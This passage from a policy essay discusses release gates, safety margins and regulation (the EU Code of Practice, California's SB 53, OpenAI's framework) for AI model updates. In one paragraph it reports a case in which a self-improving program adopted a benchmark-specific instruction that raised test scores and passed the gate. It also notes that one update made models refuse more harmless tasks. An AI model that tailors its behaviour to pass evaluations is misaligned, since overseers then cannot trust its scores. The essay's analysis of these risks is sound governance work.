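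Khan and colleagues were less strict with a later version, version 22, which they adopted without running it through the gate. It closed a loophole that let disguised attacks gain extra permissions, but it also made models refuse more harmless tasks, so it might well have failed the gate. They give their reasons and list the missing test among the paper's limitations, which amounts to a published waiver with no expiry date.

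### What the law requires

Two sets of rules already require some AI developers to set criteria in advance and explain any changes to them. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant text.

A company that signs the Code must define and justify criteria for deciding whether each serious risk is acceptable. It may release a model only if the risks meet those criteria with a safety margin. The margin allows for uncertainty and is not a loss that the company tolerates. When the company changes its safety framework, it must record what it changed, when and why, and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days. At least once a year, it must also review whether it followed the framework and explain any failure to do so.

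Some of the Code's provisions closely resemble parts of a release plan. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its case for the model's safety, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the changed version. The Code also suggests that the executive who monitors risk management be kept separate from research and product development. And it seems to prevent the chain of comparisons described earlier, in which each model gets lighter scrutiny because it resembles the last one, because the reference model must either have completed the full assessment itself or have been on the market before the Code was published.

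California's SB 53 is binding and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Its main duties apply to developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, these developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If they make a material change to it, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. They must also publish a report by the time they release a new or "substantially modified" model, though they describe in their own frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) puts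 the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, including when a developer doesn't follow its own framework.

Both sets of rules make changes harder to hide, but neither clearly stops a company from loosening a criterion for a model that has just failed. In California, a company could apparently change its framework on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish its reasons almost a month later. Medical device makers, by contrast, need the FDA's permission to loosen an authorized change plan.

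Neither set of rules normally applies to an ordinary regression. SB 53 concerns only catastrophic risks. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider other risks, including those to public mental health and those from hateful or radicalizing content. But such a risk counts only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and has a significant effect on the EU market. A 2-point loss on emotional reliance would hardly qualify by itself, though widespread damage to users' mental health might.

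OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, responds to both sets of rules and covers the Code's four named risks. OpenAI sets test scores in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a new level of danger, but its final decision also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, which puts the burden of proof on the model, as a non-inferiority test does. When it releases an updated model, it "may" run lighter tests to see whether the model needs more safeguards or a new report. It promises to publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, the same period that California allows.

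The framework does not limit how much worse an update may behave on self-harm, extremism or emotional reliance. A company could add such limits to its own framework, and California's penalty for not following the framework might then apply if the company exceeded them. It is uncertain whether a court would read the law that way, and the risk of a penalty gives the company's lawyers a reason to leave the limits out.

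### What a plan costs

The most obvious drawback is delay. For tests of the most serious risks, the Code suggests that at least 20 business days is usually appropriate. Five updates a year, roughly the pace of GPT-4o, would mean about 100 working days of testing, although a company could train the next model in the meantime. Testing for ordinary harm categories can be faster because a model grades most answers, but specialists still have to prepare fresh prompts. At a minimum, the plan should let the company restore the old version without passing any test if the new one turns out to be harmful.

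A company that publishes its plan also tells its engineers what to optimize. In *Enmo Safety*, the self-improving program adopted an instruction that began "For benchmark tool-use tasks", because the model proposing changes had been given only benchmark failures. The instruction improved the test results, so the gate accepted it. A company can reduce this problem by publishing its categories, margins and numbers of prompts while keeping the prompts secret and replacing them for each attempt. These steps don't help with harms outside the listed categories, which the team now has less reason to work on. Reviewers with a veto should therefore spend much of their time on behavior that the plan doesn't measure.

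The hardest problem to prevent is a margin so wide that it never blocks a release. Wide margins take less testing, and they make a company look as though it always keeps its promises, when a tighter margin might have forced it to publish an embarrassing waiver. The law offers little protection, because the EU Code and SB 53 both let developers choose their own thresholds.

One check is to apply the proposed margins to the company's past updates. The margins are too wide if they would have allowed an update that the company later withdrew because of harm in a listed category. The company can also publish each measured loss next to its margin. If the harassment score never falls by more than half a point in ten updates, outsiders can reasonably ask why the company needs a margin of 4 points.
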